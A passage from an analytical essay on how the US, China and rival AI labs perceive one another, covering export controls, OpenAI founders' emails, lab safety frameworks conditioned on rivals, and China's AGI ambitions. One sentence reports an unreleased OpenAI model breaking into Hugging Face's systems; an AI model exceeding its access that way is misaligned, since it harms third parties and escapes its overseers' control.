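American statements often support the suspicion. The essay quotes Amodei's hope of "isolating our worst adversaries" until they accept the coalition's bargain. Transformer quotes a post in which Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. In September 2026, Trump wrote that America was leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so".

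Limits on chip sales serve two slightly different aims, staying ahead of a rival and keeping that rival down. Anthropic openly wants to slow Chinese AI, and says it fears repression and military misuse. The charge of containment is therefore accurate about part of American policy if containment means deliberately slowing Chinese AI, but there is much weaker evidence that the United States wants to stop China from becoming prosperous.

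However, the United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which a government determined to hold China back above all else would be unlikely to do. But Sacks favours selling chips so that the world will run on American technology, and Chinese officials might see the sales as another way for the United States to keep control.

Some Chinese scholars explain American policy by fear rather than hostility. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the state-run Global Times that Americans worry China will catch up faster if the United States slows down or regulates more tightly. Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes Xin's complaint that containing China is crowding out attention to safety. According to the translators' summary in *China's AI Strategy*, the academic Di Dongsheng sees America as pursuing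 AI like a quest for divine enlightenment while fearing that China might make the breakthrough.

Research on sanctions gives some support to the idea that fear drives the controls. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), a Columbia University dissertation, Xiao uses a game-theoretic model to argue that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to disappear rather than when it is strongest. On this account, the United States restricted chips because China was approaching technological independence. China's drive for self-reliance could then have helped cause the controls that Chinese officials now cite as proof that they need it.

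### How a board game became evidence of American power

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind was a London company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and AlphaGo could only play Go. Chinese military researchers nevertheless took the win as a sign of American strength.

Xiao's dissertation uses more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to study how the People's Liberation Army reacted to AlphaGo. It estimates how much the army would have published on military AI without AlphaGo by combining comparison cases that had followed a similar path beforehand, a technique called the synthetic control method. After AlphaGo, the army published significantly more than this estimate. Xiao calls AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

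The rise in publications alone could reflect professional curiosity about an impressive machine. For example, the American Go E-Journal (2019), citing The Economist, describes a workshop at the Chinese Academy of Military Science that concluded AI could devise better tactics than a human in a game comparable to a war game.

Xiao concluded from the texts that the researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities" (quoted in Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). This belief concerns what America could do and leaves open what it would want to do. But if military planners already distrust Washington, adding the companies' capabilities to the state's makes America look more dangerous to them.

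Chen made a similar move ten years later. In one sentence, he went from two products from American technology companies to what certain countries could do to China.

### When a company looks like part of the state

There are sensible reasons to treat a private company as an arm of its government. Patell and Guest point out that governments can buy what companies build. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. Private contractors already build many American weapons. The government might also draw much closer to the AI companies later, so a Chinese planner could accept that OpenAI is independent today and still prepare for it to lose that independence.

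American executives also give readers in Beijing reason to draw this inference. Transformer reports that the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will.

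Chinese planners also risk more by wrongly treating a company as independent of the state, which could leave China undefended, than by wrongly treating it as part of the state, which wastes money and raises tensions. Cautious planners will therefore tend to treat companies and the state as one, even when the evidence is mixed.

American developers often release models to beat one another. If Chinese officials see the developers as a single American programme, they may mistake a release that OpenAI rushed out to get ahead of Google for a decision by Washington to press its advantage over China.

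Americans make the same inference about Chinese companies. OpenAI has called DeepSeek state-controlled. Johnson (2025), an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, describes a national system in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance apply the results. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces to work with civilian companies.

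The Cairo Review essay rejects the inference. It argues that all the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no military links, and that Americans largely misunderstand military-civil fusion. The army uses some of their models anyway. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, private companies have won most of the army's contracts for tools that incorporate DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, contractors can build on them without the company's help. The army's use of DeepSeek therefore doesn't show that the company takes orders from the state.

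The Party has more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones, since it permits no organised opposition and few companies could openly refuse it. In that respect, Americans have better grounds than Chinese observers for inferring the other government's intentions from what its companies do. But the inference can mislead them in the same way, by making every Chinese release look like government policy.

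### What engineers and company heads say

Some engineers at leading Chinese AI companies told the Wall Street Journal that the technology was too young for an existential threat to seem close. The newspaper wrote that the apocalypse felt like a first-world problem to some people at these companies. Researchers there said they were months or more behind American companies.

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab gave the newspaper an explanation that assumes the Americans are sincere. AI is advancing faster in the United States, she said, so people at American companies may see more dangerous things than their Chinese counterparts do. She also said that Chinese researchers lack the same culture of assessing a technology's effects on society. If she is right, a Chinese engineer could ignore an American warning without suspecting a plot to hold China back.

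Chinese developers can also see danger in AI and still continue to build it. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend two years working towards AI that can improve itself. Tang also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions.

The interviewees say little about American intentions. An engineer can try to match a competitor's model without a theory of what Washington would do with a lead. The interviews are useful mainly for showing that people inside Chinese companies can have quite different concerns from Chen's while building the technology he wants China to master. A handful of conversations with foreign reporters is not enough to establish how common those concerns are.

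### Chinese advocates of cooperation

Some Chinese specialists want joint work on safety and think American rhetoric makes it harder. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the story of an AI race "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Trump's AI Action Plan came out around the time of the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

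The remark suggests that American statements affect debates within China as well as Chinese opinions of America. Opponents of a costly safety rule in Beijing can now quote Washington's plan against it. The evidence is one participant's comment, relayed by the American researcher Samm Sacks, so it cannot show how much influence the advocates had in the first place.

In February 2025, at the Paris AI Action Summit, China introduced a network of organisations that test models and study AI risks. Although Xin Qiang criticises Washington, he also wants the major powers to agree on basic safeguards. Some of this fits official diplomacy, since calling for cooperation lets China look responsible while it objects to export controls. But private safety specialists gain less from making China look responsible, and they take some risk if officials come to see safety as an American cause.

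### Military writers and a surprise strike

Fear of attack is more direct in military writing. In January 2025, PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* by Rong and Hu (2025), two members of China's National Defense University. They urge readers to learn to work with AGI and to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". They call these two tasks the first priorities for the coming period.

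The article is worth taking seriously because one of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng, was a major general who designed the army's first large computer war-gaming system. The article switches from the ambiguous Chinese term to the English abbreviation "AGI", which its translator takes as a sign that the authors mean human-level AI and not just general-purpose tools.

Even so, the passage names no adversary, and warning against a surprise attack is part of a military teacher's job. Rong and Hu also point out that inexperience with AGI makes it easy to overestimate an adversary. The translator found no follow-up in later military writing, which turned to practical matters such as buying and using DeepSeek. The article shows that senior military thinkers considered a surprise strike possible, but not that the high command expects one from the United States.

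### State media and private belief

Nearly all these official and military texts passed through censors or editors. Editors at PLA Daily check articles against military and Party positions, and The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes strict controls on Chinese media, universities and online speech. A professor quoted in the Global Times is therefore not an independent source. Outsiders can also learn very little about how many people disagree from the absence of published dissent.

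Differences between official texts can still be informative. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), written for foreign readers, opens with Chen's call to control risks and describes AI as "a key area of global technological competition". In Chinese, Chen had called AI the main arena and discussed hostile forces at length. The Chinese version is probably the better guide to what the ministry wants Chinese officials to believe, because the English version also has to reassure foreigners.

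A Chinese newspaper can test a harsh line that the foreign ministry has not adopted, so readers who treat its editorials as official statements may think the government more hostile than it has said it is. Mint, for example, attributes to a ministry spokesman the charge that American calls for a slowdown came from a Cold War playbook, but Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) traces the phrase to a Global Times editorial from the day before. In the Global Times' own account of the briefing, the spokesman criticised fearmongering and confrontation but did not mention a playbook.

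One strength of Xiao's study is that it uses technical writing for colleagues, which is probably better evidence than editorials. But military researchers also compete for money and attention, and citing American progress may help them get both. Spending on domestic chips shows that Chinese leaders take seriously the risk of being cut off. That spending would make sense whether they thought Washington was hostile or merely frightened, and also if they simply wanted a domestic chip industry.

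Chinese officials' private beliefs may matter less than they seem to for predicting what China will do. Officials who doubt that the United States is determined to contain China still have to work from the Party's stated position, and may damage their careers by arguing against it. A doctrine that began as propaganda could therefore shape Chinese policy even if many of the officials carrying out that policy did not believe the doctrine.

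## What do rival AI companies believe about one another?

The people who run the leading American AI companies know one another far better than they know anyone in Beijing. Several founded companies together, and some left one company to start another. Yet their private messages show considerable mutual distrust, which helps explain why there are now so many frontier developers.

### Someone other than Google

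In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it "would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The project became OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages, which came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's blog posts.

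Musk was especially afraid of Google's DeepMind. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if it won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk gave no example of anything DeepMind had done to support this belief about its intentions. He was arguing for higher salaries at the time, which may have encouraged him to exaggerate. But his co-founders took the fear seriously more than a year later.

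Musk also thought the chance that DeepMind would create a "deep mind" within two or three years was probably more than 10 per cent, and he said it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That rule is reasonable for a company whose only risk is being caught unprepared. But if every company follows it, each will race against rivals it believes are stronger than they are.

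OpenAI's early spending followed the same rule. Musk wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google or Facebook. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers" to kill the new company. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers.

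### The founders turn on one another

OpenAI was founded to stop any one organisation from dominating AI, and at first it planned to do this by spreading the technology widely. In 2016 Brockman told a magazine that many agents with similar capabilities could keep any bad actor in check. But by July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led much of the research, wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 of the chips used to train AI, while OpenAI had 600. He thought exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras would put OpenAI far ahead.

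The founders worried about China too. That month Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, commenting, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman fully agreed and proposed that OpenAI become partly a for-profit company in 2018 and, at an unspecified date, a government project. The exchange suggests that some people at OpenAI sincerely feared China in the year Altman reportedly warned intelligence officials. But their fear was of theft rather than a secret Chinese programme, and Altman was not on the email.

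Musk wanted to run the for-profit company. In August, Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, told him that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI.

In September the two men wrote to Musk, objecting that his proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had said he did not want such control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiation showed that it mattered a great deal to him. Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces another part of the message, in which they said they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" and argued that OpenAI should therefore not give Musk the same opportunity.

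Brockman and Sutskever worried that Musk would keep control once OpenAI made real progress towards AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary". They could worry about this without thinking he was lying, and only a change in who holds power can remove that fear. After two years of working with Musk, they had much better evidence about him than any of the founders had about Hassabis, and they still would not rely on his word.

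Musk called the message "the final straw" and told them to leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* adds that Altman admitted to Zilis he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. Altman became chief executive after the struggle.

Musk's case against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI's investor Microsoft went before a jury in California in 2026. His claims have included fraud and breach of charitable trust, and the central question was whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. The exhibits, as summarized by The Verge, showed that Musk had largely drafted that mission and heavily influenced the company's early structure. They also confirmed how much Brockman and Sutskever had worried about his level of control. The trial added more about who designed OpenAI than about the founders' views of DeepMind, which were already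 public. Both sides had reason to choose documents that made the other look untrustworthy, so the exhibits probably make the founders' relations look worse than they usually were.

### The departures that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020. He founded Anthropic the following year with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees.

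In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said the disagreement behind the split was about how to develop powerful AI in a cautious, honest and trustworthy way. He rejected the common explanations that it was a protest against OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or against selling AI at all, pointing out that he had helped to commercialize OpenAI's GPT-3 model himself. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

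This is a competitor's account, given almost four years later, and it flatters the people who left, but it matches what they did. They chose to build another frontier developer when they could have taken university jobs or campaigned for regulation. That choice makes sense only if they thought that AGI was coming anyway and that it mattered who built it. Altman had written much the same to Musk in 2015.

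### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

The reasoning behind both companies has four premises. The first is that someone will build the technology whatever the newcomer does. The second is that this other developer would handle it worse. The third is that the newcomer has a real chance of displacing that developer and does not do more harm by joining the race than it prevents. The fourth is that the newcomer will still be the better choice once it has power, investors and rivals of its own.

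Suppose the only existing developer has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A newcomer has a 10 per cent chance of causing one and an even chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, its entry cuts the overall risk to 15 per cent. But competition makes both companies hurry. If hurrying adds 3 percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk is 18 per cent and entry is still worthwhile. If it adds 6 points, the overall risk is 21 per cent, so the newcomer has raised the risk even though it is the safer company.

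Put generally, entry reduces the risk only if

*q* × *d* > *c*

where *q* is the newcomer's chance of finishing first, *d* is how much safer it is than its rivals, and *c* is the risk that its entry adds by making everyone hurry. A company that is only slightly safer than its rivals, or unlikely to win, needs to be very sure that it is not speeding them up.

The argument goes wrong most easily when every company accepts it, because several can each believe they are the safest and at most one can be right. For example, two newcomers might join the original developer one after the other, each believing it is 10 points safer than the companies already there and expecting its entry to add 3 points of risk. The first thinks it has a one-in-two chance of winning and the second a one-in-three chance, so by the formula both should enter. If all three companies are equally careful, the risk rises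 from 20 to 26 per cent, although both newcomers entered to reduce it.

Each new AI company also makes the first premise, that somebody else will build AGI, look more plausible. In 2015 Altman wanted an alternative to Google. Since then, Amodei has left OpenAI to found Anthropic, Musk has founded xAI and Sutskever has founded Safe Superintelligence. They did not all leave OpenAI for the same reasons, but anyone asking whether somebody else will build AGI can now point to five organisations, including Google and OpenAI, rather than mainly to Google.

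OpenAI's history is the best reason to doubt the last premise. Its founders meant to prevent concentrated power, but within two years they were seeking an overwhelming advantage and accusing one another of wanting too much control. This suggests that founders' predictions about their own conduct are weak evidence, even when honest, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's founders were worse than Google would have been.

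### A race to the top

Anthropic responds to the charge that it merely adds another competitor by saying that a developer at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer as well as more capable.

One way this might work is through hiring. Amodei told Fridman that many researchers came to Anthropic for its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and said those companies then started interpretability teams too. Anthropic intends this result, even though it loses an advantage each time. Its leaders also argue that because businesses want models that behave reliably, a company that sells such models forces others to match them.

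The argument from customers is weaker. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data, but has much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's methods. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, credits the policy with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks (Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). California and New York later wrote the idea into law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Another footnote credits Meta's framework with helping to shape OpenAI's criteria, so Anthropic is not the only rival OpenAI has drawn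 on.

Critics reply that the strategy also speeds up the race. Researchers and customers will only come to a company with excellent models, so Anthropic has to keep releasing them, and each release gives its competitors a reason to hurry. In the formula above, copied safety work increases the benefit of Anthropic's entry, while faster releases increase *c*. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. The frameworks show that companies copy one another's documents, which is much easier than delaying a release because a competitor did.

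### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written their beliefs about rivals into their safety policies, but in nearly opposite ways.

OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, covers models that could greatly increase the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI commits not to release such a model without safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. But if another developer releases one without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area.

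It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so. It must also judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and say publicly that it is making the change. It must still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The conditions partly address the worry about a race to the bottom. If two companies followed this rule, neither could undercut the other, since each would have to stay above the other's level. But a third company with no such rule could lead both of them to drop almost to its own level. The condition about overall risk is also less protective than it sounds. Once one dangerous model is available, each further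 release may seem to add little risk, so several companies could each decide to release a model and together add a lot.

OpenAI is now replacing the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began doing so after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Another model, Astra, might also have reached the framework's highest danger level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, says the company was still working on a framework for its new practices.

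According to Semafor, Anthropic originally promised to stop training if its models reached a certain threshold, unless it could be sure they would be safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, describes a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but it thinks the situation is likely enough to prepare for, and it changed its policy because of that forecast about its rivals.

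The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first list includes keeping its current protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. The second list is more demanding. For instance, once AI can do the work of a top research team, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even their own chief executives could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's founders had a similar fear in 2017. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the second list on its own.

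Anthropic has made commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too. It also describes an arrangement with three main parts for restraint by many companies in several countries. Outside bodies would decide which developers must prove that their systems are safe and judge whether the proof was good enough. The rules would cover all relevant frontier developers. Countries would align their rules, including how much evidence they require, so that no country attracted developers by asking for less. Anthropic suggests that, until governments do this, independent auditors could do some of the work through voluntary schemes.

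Such an arrangement would also make safety easier to achieve. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models against the strongest thieves who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so developers inside the regime would no longer have to treat one another as threats.

The two policies differ most when a company does not know what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI can relax its stricter standard only after confirming that a rival has been careless, so it keeps that standard when it is unsure. The industry-wide standard binds Anthropic only when it is confident that its rivals are being careful. If it underestimated their care, it would hold back less than it had said it was willing to.

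Anthropic's change could also spread as its original policy did. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund worry in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they are right, the imitation that makes a race to the top possible can also lower standards.

### What the staff think is in the way

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, all from employees of frontier developers. By the next day there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

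The petition asks the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. The signers included Amodei, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab. SmarterX, an AI education company, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the petition with official statements.

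The signers asked a government for tools that would make slowing down possible, rather than asking their employers to slow down. This suggests they think the main obstacle is that companies lack a way to slow down together. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle the same way.

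Tools for checking on one another might be enough to prevent racing if the companies are in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties for racing. The petition calls for both governance and technical tools, so it is consistent with either dilemma.

Someone could also sign because they want the ability to slow down later, without wanting a slowdown now. The signers chose themselves, so their number is weak evidence of what most AI workers think. None of the employers that SiliconANGLE names is Chinese, which matters because the request is about an international effort. Executives are also more comfortable blaming the lack of coordination than explaining why they have not used the power they already have.

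Three weeks later OpenAI did use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research. Anthropic announced a delay of its own in November. So a company frightened by its own models can slow down alone, at least for weeks. The claim that nobody can do so is more plausible for a pause of many months, when rivals could catch up or pull ahead.

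Brockman and Altman returned to the problem at the end of November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still argued, as OpenAI's founders had, that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. But they said that OpenAI makes its safety decisions without knowing whether other labs have comparable standards. OpenAI can read the safety frameworks that most of those labs publish, but it can't tell whether a rival will keep to its framework when doing so means falling behind.

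## How accurate are beliefs about rivals?

The most consequential belief about a rival today is that China is racing to build AGI before the United States. Americans use it to justify faster development and export controls. The belief combines a claim about Chinese companies with a claim about the Chinese state. The two need separate tests because only the state could order chips, money and researchers into a single project.

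### What Beijing has written down

The best evidence against the belief is what China's leaders have told their own officials to do. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation, with details on crop breeding, care for the elderly and public tenders. It does not list AGI among its goals. Its main numerical targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It sets no target for how capable China's models should be, and a government that expected AGI to settle the contest between great powers would probably have set one.

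But the same document would also suit officials who did want AGI. Its goals include new model architectures, better AI chips and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, all of which an AGI project would need.

The 15th Five-Year Plan promises to explore paths to AGI, which AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls the most novel addition to the plan's passages on AI development. The term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023. The newsletter still describes the wording as cautious, since "exploring" implies neither a deadline nor confidence in one method. The previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, while the new one is mostly about applying it. The only specific AI risks the new plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, which suggests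 that the government does not expect to build AI as capable as a person within five years.

Other readers were struck by the plan's ambition. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights its promise of "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other technologies. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes the plan as mainly about broad deployment, though it also includes frontier work. These readings are compatible, because a country can lead in AI by having the best model or by using AI more widely than anyone else.

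### Has China begun to pool its computing power?

Earlier in 2026, Transformer argued that any serious state-led effort to build AGI would have to centralise computing power, and that Beijing had made no concerted move to do so.

Beijing has since announced several plans to pool computing power. In June, *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a $295 billion plan for a national grid of data centres running mostly on Chinese chips. The industry ministry wants to more than quadruple the country's AI computing capacity by 2030, with clusters of up to 100,000 chips for the most ambitious projects, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026). In October, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for an integrated national computing network. A November roadmap added a unified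 national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources, according to Global Times' *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks* (2026).

The claim that Beijing has made no move to centralise is therefore out of date. Whether these plans suggest an AGI project depends on what the network is for. Officials describe it as a public utility, like electricity. In China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory, sets out three stages. The first is a live database of the country's computing resources, which already covers about 70 per cent of them. In the second, selected companies will begin to share tasks over the next five years. The third, in which work moves freely between providers, could take one or two decades, while many Americans expect the AI race to end within a few years. A utility would also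 spread computing power among many users instead of taking it away from most of them, as a crash programme would.

The prominent network scientist Liu Yunjie has proposed something closer to a crash programme. He argues in Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal, that China cannot copy the West's approach because of the foreign blockade on advanced chips, and should instead link its scattered data centres into one immense supercomputer (translated in Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*). He cites tests in which training a model across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 per cent as efficient as training it in one place. If that holds for the largest models, Beijing could carry out a huge training run without first building a huge data centre, and a national scheduling platform would help. But Liu justifies the plan on grounds of industry, defence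 and digital sovereignty rather than AGI, and he has an obvious professional interest in promoting networks.

China has large single sites too. In July the state-backed manufacturer Sugon announced that it had completed a cluster of 100,000 AI chips using only Chinese technology. None of these clusters was announced as reserved for one developer or one model, which a crash programme would probably require.

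### The gap in investment

Private investment in American AI reached $285 billion in 2025, according to a summary of New York Times reporting by the Greek news site Enikos. Chinese funds guided by the state put about $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. This comparison understates China's spending because it leaves out private Chinese money and the hundreds of billions of dollars that the government and state banks promised in 2025. The Chinese industry ministry's plans include about $534 billion for information infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year, although some of it will pay for ordinary networks.

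Low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips rather than low ambition. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its export controls on chips, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Beijing's choices between speed and its other goals are more revealing. The USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, reports in *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026) that Chinese leaders have pressed AI developers to use domestic hardware. A government that wanted AGI first above all would presumably let its developers buy every Nvidia chip Washington was willing to sell. Exame reports that Beijing did allow DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 early in 2026, so the preference is not absolute. Still, Beijing seems willing to give up some speed for independence. That fits poorly with a sprint to AGI but could suit a government preparing for a long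 contest in which Washington might cut off supplies at any time.

### The evidence that China is racing

The companies' ambitions are clear. DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a stock market listing on its own attempt to develop AGI. Alibaba's plan goes further and aims for superintelligence.

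Such statements help attract investors and recruits, but some Chinese companies have become quite specific about method. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The blogger has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they have less reason than their American competitors to think coming second would be a disaster.

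Janes, the defence publisher, reports that China's five-year plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems. Such military use is weaker evidence that China is pursuing AGI than it looks, because an army does not need AGI to coordinate drones or use DeepSeek's models.

Beijing seems to have begun treating its best AI models as strategic assets, and the strongest evidence is what it did in 2026. According to Mint, it reacted with alarm when Anthropic released Mythos, a model for finding software flaws, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Zhipu said in August that it had. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. They had not reached a decision,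 but governments don't usually worry about foreigners using a technology they regard as the new electricity. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considered it plausible that Beijing would keep a Chinese equivalent of Mythos entirely inside laboratories and ministries.

In November, an article in Qiushi warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The article makes it hard to argue that Beijing never thinks about very powerful AI. But it did not call for a slowdown, and fear of losing control can motivate either restraint or haste.

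By early December 2026, the belief was partly right. Leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and Beijing wants them near the frontier. Beijing was racing when it pushed them to match Mythos, because it was reacting to a rival. But it was racing to keep up, and there is little evidence that it will sacrifice its other aims to reach AGI first.

### Pursuing both at once

A state can easily want both wide economic use of AI and frontier capability. A developer that sells AI to factories earns money to train its next model, which then gives the factories better tools. The same data centres can often both train models and run them for customers. Yet wide use and frontier capability are often presented as alternatives. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), for example, describes China as obsessed with control and adoption, and America as waging a different kind of contest.

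A government that is unsure whether AGI is close has a further reason to combine adoption with support for a few strong developers. Adoption is useful even if AGI never arrives, and strong developers would let the government sprint for AGI later. Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important part of the competition, but it also warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster, and a Chinese official could have reached the same conclusion.

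Building AGI and spreading AI adoption are conflicting aims when chips are scarce. A government that put AGI first would take chips from ordinary users and give one or two developers exclusive use of the largest clusters for months. It would probably also merge research teams and stop them from publishing their best models. A government that cared mainly about adoption would spread the chips across industries and provinces.

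The national computing grid is weak evidence of Beijing's aims, because Beijing would probably build one whether or not it was sprinting for AGI. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a sprint, and expects to see a grid with 90 per cent probability if Beijing is sprinting and 80 per cent if it is not. Seeing the grid should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 22 per cent. Seeing one developer get exclusive use of the largest clusters would be much stronger evidence. If the analyst gives that a 60 per cent chance under a sprint and a 5 per cent chance otherwise, seeing it should raise the estimate from 20 to 75 per cent.

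The test could miss a sprint toward AGI that didn't involve concentrating chips. Transformer notes that several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. A government that acted on this view might concentrate its best robotics laboratories instead.

### The German bomb

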